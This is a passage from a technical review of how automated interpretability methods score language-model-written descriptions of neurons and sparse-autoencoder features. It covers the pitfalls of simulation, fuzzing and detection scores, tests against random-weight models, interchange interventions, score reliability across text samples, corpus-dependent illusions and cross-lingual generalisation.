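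The reason is that the simulation score combines two abilities. A simulator can predict which excerpts have high activations on average, and it can predict which tokens within an excerpt have the highest. The correlation r splits exactly into a part for each:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and simulated activations within excerpts, computed after subtracting each excerpt's average from its values. r_b is the correlation between the true and simulated excerpt averages, with longer excerpts counting for more. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations.

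In the earlier example of a strong excerpt with activations (0, 0, 10, 0) and a random one with (0, 0, 0, 0), the averages are 2.5 and 0. The total variation around the overall average of 1.25 is 87.5, of which 12.5 lies between the excerpts. So η² = 12.5/87.5 = 0.14 and η = 0.38. Three different simulations would score as follows:

| Simulated, strong excerpt | Simulated, random excerpt | Part within excerpts | Part between excerpts | r |
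|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0, 4, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

The top row shows the earlier simulation, which identifies the right excerpt but not the token. The simulation in the middle row finds the right token but also predicts a peak in the random excerpt, so it gets no credit for telling the excerpts apart. The simulation in the bottom row finds the token and tells the excerpts apart fairly well.

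A simulation that is constant within each excerpt can score at most η, and it reaches η only if its values rise in proportion to the excerpts' true average activations. In OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288, so anyone who knew only the average activation of each excerpt could score much higher than GPT-4.

The split can also change how we interpret a comparison between simulators. Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of generating text. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of this lead came from telling excerpts apart and only 0.010 from locating tokens. Jev had no detectable lead in rank correlation, which gives less weight to a few large peaks.

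### Random offsets and shuffled descriptions

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from web text for 49 of the GPT-2 small features. Each feature had about five excerpts that activated it, with the peak at a random position, and five random ones. Predicting activity only at the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.732 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts, but 0.003 on the new ones. Predicting it only at the best single position for all features, chosen using the true activations, gives 0.015 on the new excerpts.

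Joining several old excerpts into longer ones does not work, because activations still peak in the middle of each original excerpt. Recomputing activations also requires including the start-of-text marker. For the typical feature, the correlation between Chen's values and Neuronpedia's was 0.98 with the marker and 0.08 without it.

The other safeguard is a shuffled-description control. The researcher scores each unit again with a description that belongs to a different unit and leaves everything else unchanged. If the score hardly falls, the scorer must be getting it from something other than the description. On the new excerpts, the results were:

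| Simulator | Right description | Shuffled description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Both simulators therefore relied on the descriptions. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) also came from locating tokens within excerpts. The result for Llama is less impressive, because choosing the best position for each feature, again using the correct answers, gives 0.171. On OpenAI's neurons, shuffling the descriptions lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017.

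A large drop in score when descriptions are shuffled shows that the scorer uses the descriptions, but not that they are accurate. An overly broad description could still pass this control easily, because most shuffled descriptions would be far worse.

Fuzzing needs a different fix, because the cue is in the marks. Chen shows that a rule based only on the marks has a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed on active and inactive items. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. One could copy the marks for each inactive excerpt from a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same length. TV would then be 0, and no rule based only on the marks could do better than guessing on average. Chen has not yet built or tested such items.

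### Whether the scorers used these cues

Chen tested whether language models take this shortcut by looking for items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but found only 16 for each scorer in a set of 50 features. All three scorers rejected the five inactive excerpts with a mark in the centre and accepted nine or ten of the 11 active excerpts without one. This suggests that they weren't following the rule, though 16 items are too few to be sure.

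The evidence on whether scorers count marks is less clear. The scorers did somewhat better on features for which the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have used the number of marks, or the scorers and the rule may both do better on features with sharp peaks. Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions scored only 0.51 in fuzzing, which is some evidence against counting, because a scorer that relied on the marks alone would have done well with any description. But Paulo and colleagues may have placed the marks differently in those tests.

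The shortcuts would do the most damage if they changed which features score highest, but Chen, using a criterion set in advance, did not find a harmful reordering. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new excerpts, and of 0.51 with the scores from predicting the middle token. However, the test was not very sensitive. With artificial scores, it detected a problem only when the position cue made up at least about 60% of the mixture.

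Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones. The new excerpts are also longer and include a larger share of random text, so the cue may not explain the whole difference. But scoring one model's features on centred excerpts and another's on random ones could produce a gap of this size even if the descriptions were equally good.

Scorers trained on such excerpts are a greater concern. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's excerpts are active. On new features, it scored 0.526 when trained with descriptions and 0.438 when trained without them. The version trained with descriptions fell to 0.193 on the excerpts with random offsets.

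### High scores for untrained models

Even if the scorer relies on the description, a high score does not show that the subject model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. These weights were either the ones the model had before training or random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights. As a control, they also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no feature could consistently respond to a particular word.

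They described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the control was close to chance. The gap was wider for the smallest models, where random versions did relatively badly. (The control also provides some evidence that the scorer was not relying on the marks. Its items came from the same software, so a rule based on the marks should have worked there too.)

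Random weights can produce describable features because a random network still processes the same word in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "small" or "tasks", two of the paper's examples. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random versions. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still scored high, a difference from the random versions that the average score does not show.

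Descriptions can be inaccurate even when the average scores are similar. In one random version, the excerpts that most strongly activated one feature all contained "Stark", in names such as "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". But the explainer described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

The result led to a debate about whether SAEs find anything meaningful. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation method and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that the random-model examples in the paper were all of this kind. Commenters also noted that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token features,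 along with others they could not interpret. Heap and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with these replies. They say that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used a trained subject model and made part of the SAE random. It fixed either the features' directions or the encoder weights at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from where they started. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Paulo and colleagues' SAE with random weights did much worse, but no part of it had been trained, whereas the restricted SAEs could still adapt their remaining parts. The limit on movement was also fairly loose.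 A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point could still have a component of 0.6 in a new direction, which may be enough to pick up a real pattern.

These findings affect comparisons between models because two features with the description "the word 'small'" might match even if one of the models has never been trained. Researchers could estimate how common such matches are by repeating the comparison with a copy of one model that has random weights. If the copy's features match the other model's almost as often as the trained model's do, most of the matches reflect the words in the text rather than what the models have learned.

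## Testing whether a description is true of the neuron

A description can predict a neuron's activations on the scoring text and still be false. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI scored each description on five of the excerpts that most strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. In this example, the first five all contain "2000", so the description fits them. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though it is wrong about "2001".

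### Active on all and only the text described

Huang, Geiger and colleagues give a version of this example in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treat a description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that fits the description and on no other text. The claim is false if the neuron is inactive on any text that fits or active on any text that doesn't.

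To find text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. To find text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. They therefore used a simple program for descriptions that depend on spelling.

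They summarised the results with three numbers:

precision = share of the fitting items that activate the neuron

recall = share of the activating items that fit the description

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The test covered 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, meaning that over a third of the text that fit a description did not activate the neuron. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the description. The average F1 was 0.56. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00. Higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but a correlation would be hard to detect in a sample whose scores all lie between 0.8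 and 1.

One neuron had the description "days of the week", but it was also active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it was inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues replaced the adjectives in its test sentences with their opposites, for example changing a pandemic's "negligible" impact on the economy to a "drastic" one, and the neuron was about as active as before. They inspected 100 descriptions with low-recall errors and found at least six where the neuron also responded to opposites. In most of the error cases, the neuron was active on text that shared a theme unrelated to the description, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

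The test counts any activation above zero as a response. This makes it lenient on precision, because even a very weak response to a fitting word is enough. It is also strict on recall, since a weak response to an unrelated word counts as an error. OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's behavior when it is most active, so a recall of 0.50 does not contradict its claim.

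Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly true or false. Over 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which doesn't make clear whether pasta counts. Similarly, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their test sets, and they suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language than in English. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-performing descriptions are extremely vague.

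### Swapping activations between two prompts

Even if "locations" accurately describes what activates a neuron, GPT-2 XL may not use that neuron to keep track of locations. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another.

One of their tasks has prompts like "The capital of Canada is", which GPT-2 XL correctly completes with "Ottawa". To test a neuron with the description "locations", a researcher would do the following:

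1. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and record the neuron's activation at "Italy".
2. Run the model on "The capital of Canada is", but set the neuron's activation at "Canada" to the recorded value. The model computes everything else as usual.
3. Check the next token. If the neuron carries the location, the model should now answer "Rome". If it still answers "Ottawa", the test has found no evidence that it does.

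For neurons in the second half of the model, the swap takes place at the last token of the prompt instead. The researchers tested two tasks for each of six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals), using 256 pairs of prompts per task. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer as predicted on any of the 12 tasks.

They also swapped groups of neurons. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to the whole layer. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size, though neurons with descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Groups that the researchers had chosen for being highly active on the relevant words and less active on others did much better than both the description-based and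 the random groups. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the causal effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons.

The failure of single-neuron swaps is weak evidence against any particular description. If hundreds of neurons jointly represent the country, changing one may leave the answer at "Ottawa" even if that neuron's description is perfect. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that concepts are widely distributed. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations of one or more neurons whether text fits a description. With a single neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the described neuron and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, it was 0.73 for those with the most similar descriptions and 0.69 for random ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causal effects.

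The results for groups are harder to dismiss, because other groups of the same size did change the answers. But the researchers chose those successful groups by their activations on the test prompts, which gave them an advantage, because GPT-4 had written its descriptions from other text. The choice of task also matters. Two neurons could both be described as "numerical values" even if one detects numbers and the other compares them, and a task might depend on only one of them.

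One could also reply that a description of a neuron's inputs need not claim that the neuron has any causal role. OpenAI's explainer is given only excerpts and the neuron's activations on them, so its descriptions are about inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng separate explaining how inputs lead to activations from explaining how activations affect outputs, and the two may need different descriptions and tests. On this view, "locations" can be a true description of a neuron that hardly affects the model's output.

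This reply defends the descriptions but limits their use. People choosing which neurons to edit need the causal claim to be true, and on most of the tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions would have been about as good as choosing at random. Feldhus and Kopf report a growing demand for causal tests. Atkinson and Feucht criticise OpenAI for relying on predicted activations even though it had proposed a causal test, ablation scoring.

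### Units with known descriptions

Nobody knows the right description of a real neuron in advance, but researchers can construct an artificial unit and check whether a method finds the rule they built into it. OpenAI released a few examples called neuron puzzles. Each has a correct description, some false ones, and sentences with activations that follow a known rule. A scoring method that works should rank the correct description first.

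*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents over 2,000 constructed functions, most of them operations on numbers or strings, such as reversing a word. Some of the others imitate neurons. In the function for "plants and botany", for example, a language model judges whether a word is associated with that concept, and the function returns the probability that the model answers yes. It should return a high value for "garden" and a low one for "car". When the team checked such functions, the average output was 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. Sixty functions respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. Other functions have exceptions, such as one that maps countries to their capitals but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia.

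The best method tested was an agent built on a language model, which chose its own inputs, observed the outputs and revised its hypothesis. It still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its descriptions tended to capture the general pattern but miss local details. For example, the description "maps countries to capitals" would miss the exception for Asia. Since most of the functions don't resemble neurons, 48% is not an estimate of how often neuron descriptions are wrong.

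Schwettmann and colleagues' method for grading verbal descriptions may also miss some errors. A language model reads the description and picks the matching example from three input-output pairs, two of which come from other functions. A completely wrong description would usually fail, but one that is slightly too broad could pass.

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023), by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), in which a language model summarises the short word sequences that most activate a unit, then writes new text from the summary. The score is the difference between the unit's average activation on this text and on unrelated text, divided by the standard deviation of its activation. If the averages are 5 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the score is 2.

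To test SASC, the researchers built 54 artificial units from phrases such as "contains sarcasm". A unit's output rises as the embedding of the input text gets closer to the embedding of the unit's phrase. SASC recovered 88% of the phrases, compared with 75% for a simpler method. Its score fell to 67% when the researchers restricted the text it drew word sequences from, and to 68% when they added noise to the units. Atkinson and Feucht point out that, even in the restricted version, the text SASC drew from came from the same dataset as the phrases, which may have made the task easier. Each unit also has only one meaning, so the results may not apply to polysemantic neurons. In BERT, a real language model, the researchers used SASC to describe learned directions similar to SAE features, not individual neurons.

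Atkinson and Feucht also describe a test of this kind for vision models that used MAIA, an agent that generates and edits images to find out what activates a unit. On artificial units with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from MILAN, the earlier captioning method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

### Measures that miss broad or narrow descriptions

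Whether a test detects an error also depends on how it turns the results into a score. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a vision model unit that activates on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on three of the six. The description "animals" has a recall of 1, the same as "pets", because it fits every image that activates the unit. "Dogs" has a precision of 1, also the same as "pets", because every dog activates the unit. F1 distinguishes all three descriptions, with scores of 1 for "pets", 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.67 for "animals".

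They turned this idea into two sanity checks. Both start with correct labels showing which inputs contain a concept. The missing labels test deletes a random half of these labels, imitating a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the same number of labels to other inputs at random, imitating a description that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the percentage of units for which the score fell, and a measure needed more than 90% to pass.

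| Measure | Example of its use | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Asking people whether the strongest examples fit | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | Testing on text written from the description | 46 | 100 |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues' observational test | 94 | 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 99 | 54 |
| AUC, from activations on fitting and other text | PRISM | 53 | 100 |
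| Pearson correlation, random sample | Simulation on random text | 99 | 100 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sample | OpenAI's top-and-random scores | 88 | 60 |

The failures come mainly from rare concepts. If a unit is active on one of 1,000 excerpts, and a description fits that excerpt and one other, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. But the description correctly rejects 998 of the 999 inactive excerpts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, almost the same as for a perfect description. Testing on top-and-random sets usually misses such errors too, as in the example of "2001". Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why descriptions with high simulation scores did so badly in the observational test.

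Tests that generate text from the description tend to have the opposite bias: they give high scores to descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron activates on text about any cat and its description is "black cats", every generated text about a black cat will activate it, and the description will get an excellent score. One remedy is to measure precision on generated text and recall on natural text, as Huang and colleagues did.

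Six of the eight settings in these sanity checks used vision models. The other two used GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, but tested output units that each predict one particular token rather than MLP neurons. The difficulty with rare concepts is mathematical, so it should apply to MLP neurons too.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared how well the measures rank correct descriptions above incorrect ones, mostly for output units whose concepts are known. Pearson correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. A measure can pass both sanity checks and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passed both, but in one experiment, adding the same constant to all activations made it nearly useless for finding the right description.

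### Bad descriptions and bad features

Puri and colleagues use four measures to try to distinguish wrong descriptions from units that have no simple description. They tested the measures on both neurons and SAE features, but only in language models.

Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the unit more than ordinary text does. For responsiveness and purity, a language model judges which natural excerpts contain the concept. Responsiveness is high if excerpts with the concept activate the unit more than those without it, and purity is high if the strongest activations occur only on excerpts with the concept.

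Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept:

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

Here R₀ is the share of generated texts that contain the concept when the unit is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. Negative results count as zero. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the unit off and 28% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.2.

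One unit was active on the expression "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because most sentences about belts don't contain the expression. This pattern suggests a unit with a clear meaning and an imprecise description. Another unit's description captured the main concept but had low purity, which Puri and colleagues attribute to polysemanticity. A poor description can also lower purity, as seems to have happened with many of Transluce's descriptions.

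In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of neurons averaged 0.67 for clarity and 0.61 for purity, while those of SAE features averaged 0.57 and 0.69. The features seem to have more specific meanings that are harder to describe precisely. Neurons in layer 12 had the lowest clarity, responsiveness and purity of the four layers tested. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 of them by hand and found them highly polysemantic, so the low scores were probably due at least partly to the neurons themselves.

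Average faithfulness was about 0.01 for the neurons, compared with 0.16 for the SAE features. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' failure to change answers through single neurons. But the comparison between neurons and features is uneven, because Puri and colleagues multiplied a neuron's current activation, which may have been small, whereas they set each SAE feature to multiples of its highest observed activation. Neurons that suppress a concept also get no credit under this measure.

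The following table shows which errors each test can detect and where researchers have applied it.

| Test | Applied to | Too broad | Too narrow | Wrong concept | No causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a top-and-random set | Language models | Often missed | Usually | Yes | No |
| Precision and recall on text chosen to expose errors | Language models (neurons) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
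| Interchange intervention | Language models (neurons) | No | No | Not separately | Yes, for the chosen task, unless the concept is spread over many neurons |
| Comparison with a known description | Artificial units for text and images | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Activation on text written from the description, including clarity | Language models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Responsiveness and purity | Language models (neurons and SAE features) | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
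| Faithfulness | Language models (neurons and SAE features) | No | No | Not separately | Yes, except for units that suppress a concept |

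## How the explainer, prompt and text sample change labels and scores

Neuronpedia lists two descriptions of SAE feature 7114 in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash described it with a single character, "{". OpenAI's o4-mini described it as active on the "assistant" role label, the word that marks the chatbot's turn in a conversation. Someone looking for the feature's counterpart in another model would search among code features based on the first description, but among chat-formatting features based on the second.

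The disagreement may come from the prompts rather than the explainers. o4-mini's prompt used OpenAI's token-and-activation format, while Gemini's used one called np_max-act. The two models may also have received different excerpts. The tokens that the feature promotes don't settle the question, since the top ten include "sql", "Club" and "commended". Finding the cause would require changing the explainer, the prompt and the excerpts one at a time.

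### Changing one step at a time

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports an experiment of this kind on SAE features of two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. The researchers aimed for about 250 features in each part of the experiment. They described and scored the same features several times, each time changing one of the following:

- the corpus: the Pile (a mixed collection of text), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
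- the draw: five random selections of ten excerpts, each from the 100 that most strongly activated the feature
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, with the same excerpts and prompt
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash always did the scoring, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

To measure how well the features kept their scores, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient:

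ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features is how much their scores consistently differ from one another, and the variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the measurement is repeated. If each feature's score stays the same in every repetition, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1. If the ICC is near 0, a feature's score in one repetition barely predicts its score in the next. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good.

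Three made-up features show why comparing average scores is not enough:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Average | ICC with first draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Second draw, similar scores | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Second draw, different order | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, but in the last one the best feature has become the worst. (A share of variance can't really be negative. The estimate can be, if a feature's own scores differ more than the scores of different features do.)

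The actual results were as follows, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

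Rewording the description hardly changed the simulation scores. Using a different explainer changed them more, and drawing a new sample of text excerpts produced scores essentially unrelated to the original ones.

The paraphrase results may be somewhat inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for simulation on Pythia fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, but for purity it fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

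Fuzzing did badly in every row, and the researchers conclude that it responds to surface wording. Another possible reason is that average fuzzing scores were only about 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If nearly all features score close to chance, there are few real differences between them for the ICC to measure, and small errors can reorder them.

### How unreliable are the draws?

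The near-zero values for draws are the most worrying result, but they may exaggerate the problem. These are the average simulation scores in each draw:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If each feature's excerpts had been selected independently at random, lucky and unlucky selections should have mostly cancelled out over 150 or more features, and the same pattern should not have appeared in two unrelated models. Perhaps the random seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 excerpts, so that all features got easy excerpts or all got hard ones.

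A shift shared by all features lowers the ICC even if their order stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because shifts of this size would still have left an ICC of roughly 0.55 on Pythia if the features had kept their order perfectly. The order changed too. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than two random lists would. On Pythia, they shared less than one feature on average. Between paraphrases, the overlap was 28 times the chance level for Pythia and 44 times for Apertus.

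The researchers describe the simulation scores as correlations over tokens, but in the prompt they print, they ask the scorer for one number per text, so the scores may be correlations over texts instead. Because a correlation over a handful of texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens, OpenAI's procedure, which predicts every token, might be more stable than these figures suggest.

The study's main purpose was to check whether scores can be used to compare types of SAE. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each step of the procedure and how much from the type of SAE. For simulation on Pythia, draws accounted for at least half of the variation and SAE type for less than 7%, though the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures. Because features in one SAE have no known counterparts in another, the researchers could compare only the overall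 distributions of scores and may have missed differences between individual features.

Comparing the average scores of two subject models presents the same difficulty, because their units don't come in matching pairs either. If one model's descriptions were scored on a draw that happened to raise scores and the other's on a draw that lowered them, the first model would look easier to describe. The researchers recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between top features.

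Their own evidence covers only SAE features from one layer of each model, with one scorer and two explainers, both small commercial models, so it doesn't show how stable the scores of neurons are.

### Similar descriptions with different scores

One might hope to avoid all this repetition by checking whether the descriptions stay the same. The researchers tried this by converting each description into an embedding and measuring the cosine similarity between pairs, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The averages were high throughout:

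| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Paraphrase | 0.942 | 0.949 |

A second measure, BERTScore, which compares the descriptions token by token, gave similar results. Drawing new text samples changed the descriptions less than changing the explainer did, but it lowered simulation scores far more.

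Feature 2208 of Pythia is the clearest case. In three of the five draws, Gemini Flash wrote the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the description was identical, the difference must have come from the scoring text or the scorer. In the other two draws the wording was slightly different, and one of those descriptions scored −0.18. The detection score was 0.65 in all five draws.

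Feature 63699 of Apertus received four unrelated descriptions from the four corpora: headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. Each description had a simulation score between 0.68 and 0.82 on its own corpus. A researcher who had used only one of these corpora would have seen a respectable score and had no reason to doubt the description.

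The average cosine similarity of those four descriptions was 0.836. Another Apertus feature had descriptions about titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, with a similarity of 0.814. Descriptions with no obvious concept in common can therefore score above 0.8 with this embedding model, so such a score is little evidence that they agree. A researcher who wants to use these similarities to judge agreement needs to know what unrelated descriptions typically score.

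### One unit and three kinds of text

Researchers knew the danger of relying on a single corpus before language models wrote descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated units of BERT, an older Google language model. Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token representing the whole sentence, rather than hidden units of an MLP layer.

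Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 was most active on those asking about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it was most active on sentences about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each set alone would suggest a simple description, but the three descriptions have nothing in common.

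To see how common this was, two researchers judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it had been chosen for high activations or at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for single units but in only four of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not imagining patterns everywhere. However, both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 units. The units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

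The sentences furthest along a random direction can show a pattern because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents it. Sentences from different datasets lie in different parts of the space, so the furthest ten in another dataset share a different topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that top sentences with a recognisable pattern were closer together, relative to their nearest neighbours, than those without one.

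Unusual sentences contributed to the problem. The 1% of Quora sentences most distant from the others took up 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, so people often saw the same few sentences for different units. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the unusual sentences.

For about 1.6% of pairs of a unit and a word, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the unit's activation rose in all four datasets. This is far more pairs than would be expected by chance. A unit can thus have a consistent relation to some words even when its top sentences suggest a different pattern in each dataset.

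It is unclear how far these results apply to MLP neurons. In BERT, random directions were as easy to interpret as single units, unlike in Bau and colleagues' image classifier. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is also less likely for neurons that predict a particular next token, because they should do so in any context. Its experiments used the Pile, and the excerpts that activated neurons most strongly came from at least two of its component datasets. This helps, but the researchers concede that these excerpts could still all be of one kind if the neuron activates most on that kind.

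Different descriptions of the same feature can also both be right when they come from different corpora. Gemini Flash described feature 7223 of Pythia as responding to species of bacteria in the context of infection on the Pile, and to computer viruses on GitHub. The feature may respond to infection in both senses, which would not be clear from either corpus alone.

### The same meaning in another language or script

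A description based on English excerpts doesn't show how a feature behaves in other languages. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using SAE features of Gemma-3-27B and 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

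Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes, but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

Karne then selected features that seemed to respond to meaning. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, alphabet and wording. Its description on Neuronpedia also had to be about content and not about, say, punctuation or a particular language, as judged by a language model. If a feature really responds to the content described, it should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which it wasn't:

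| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

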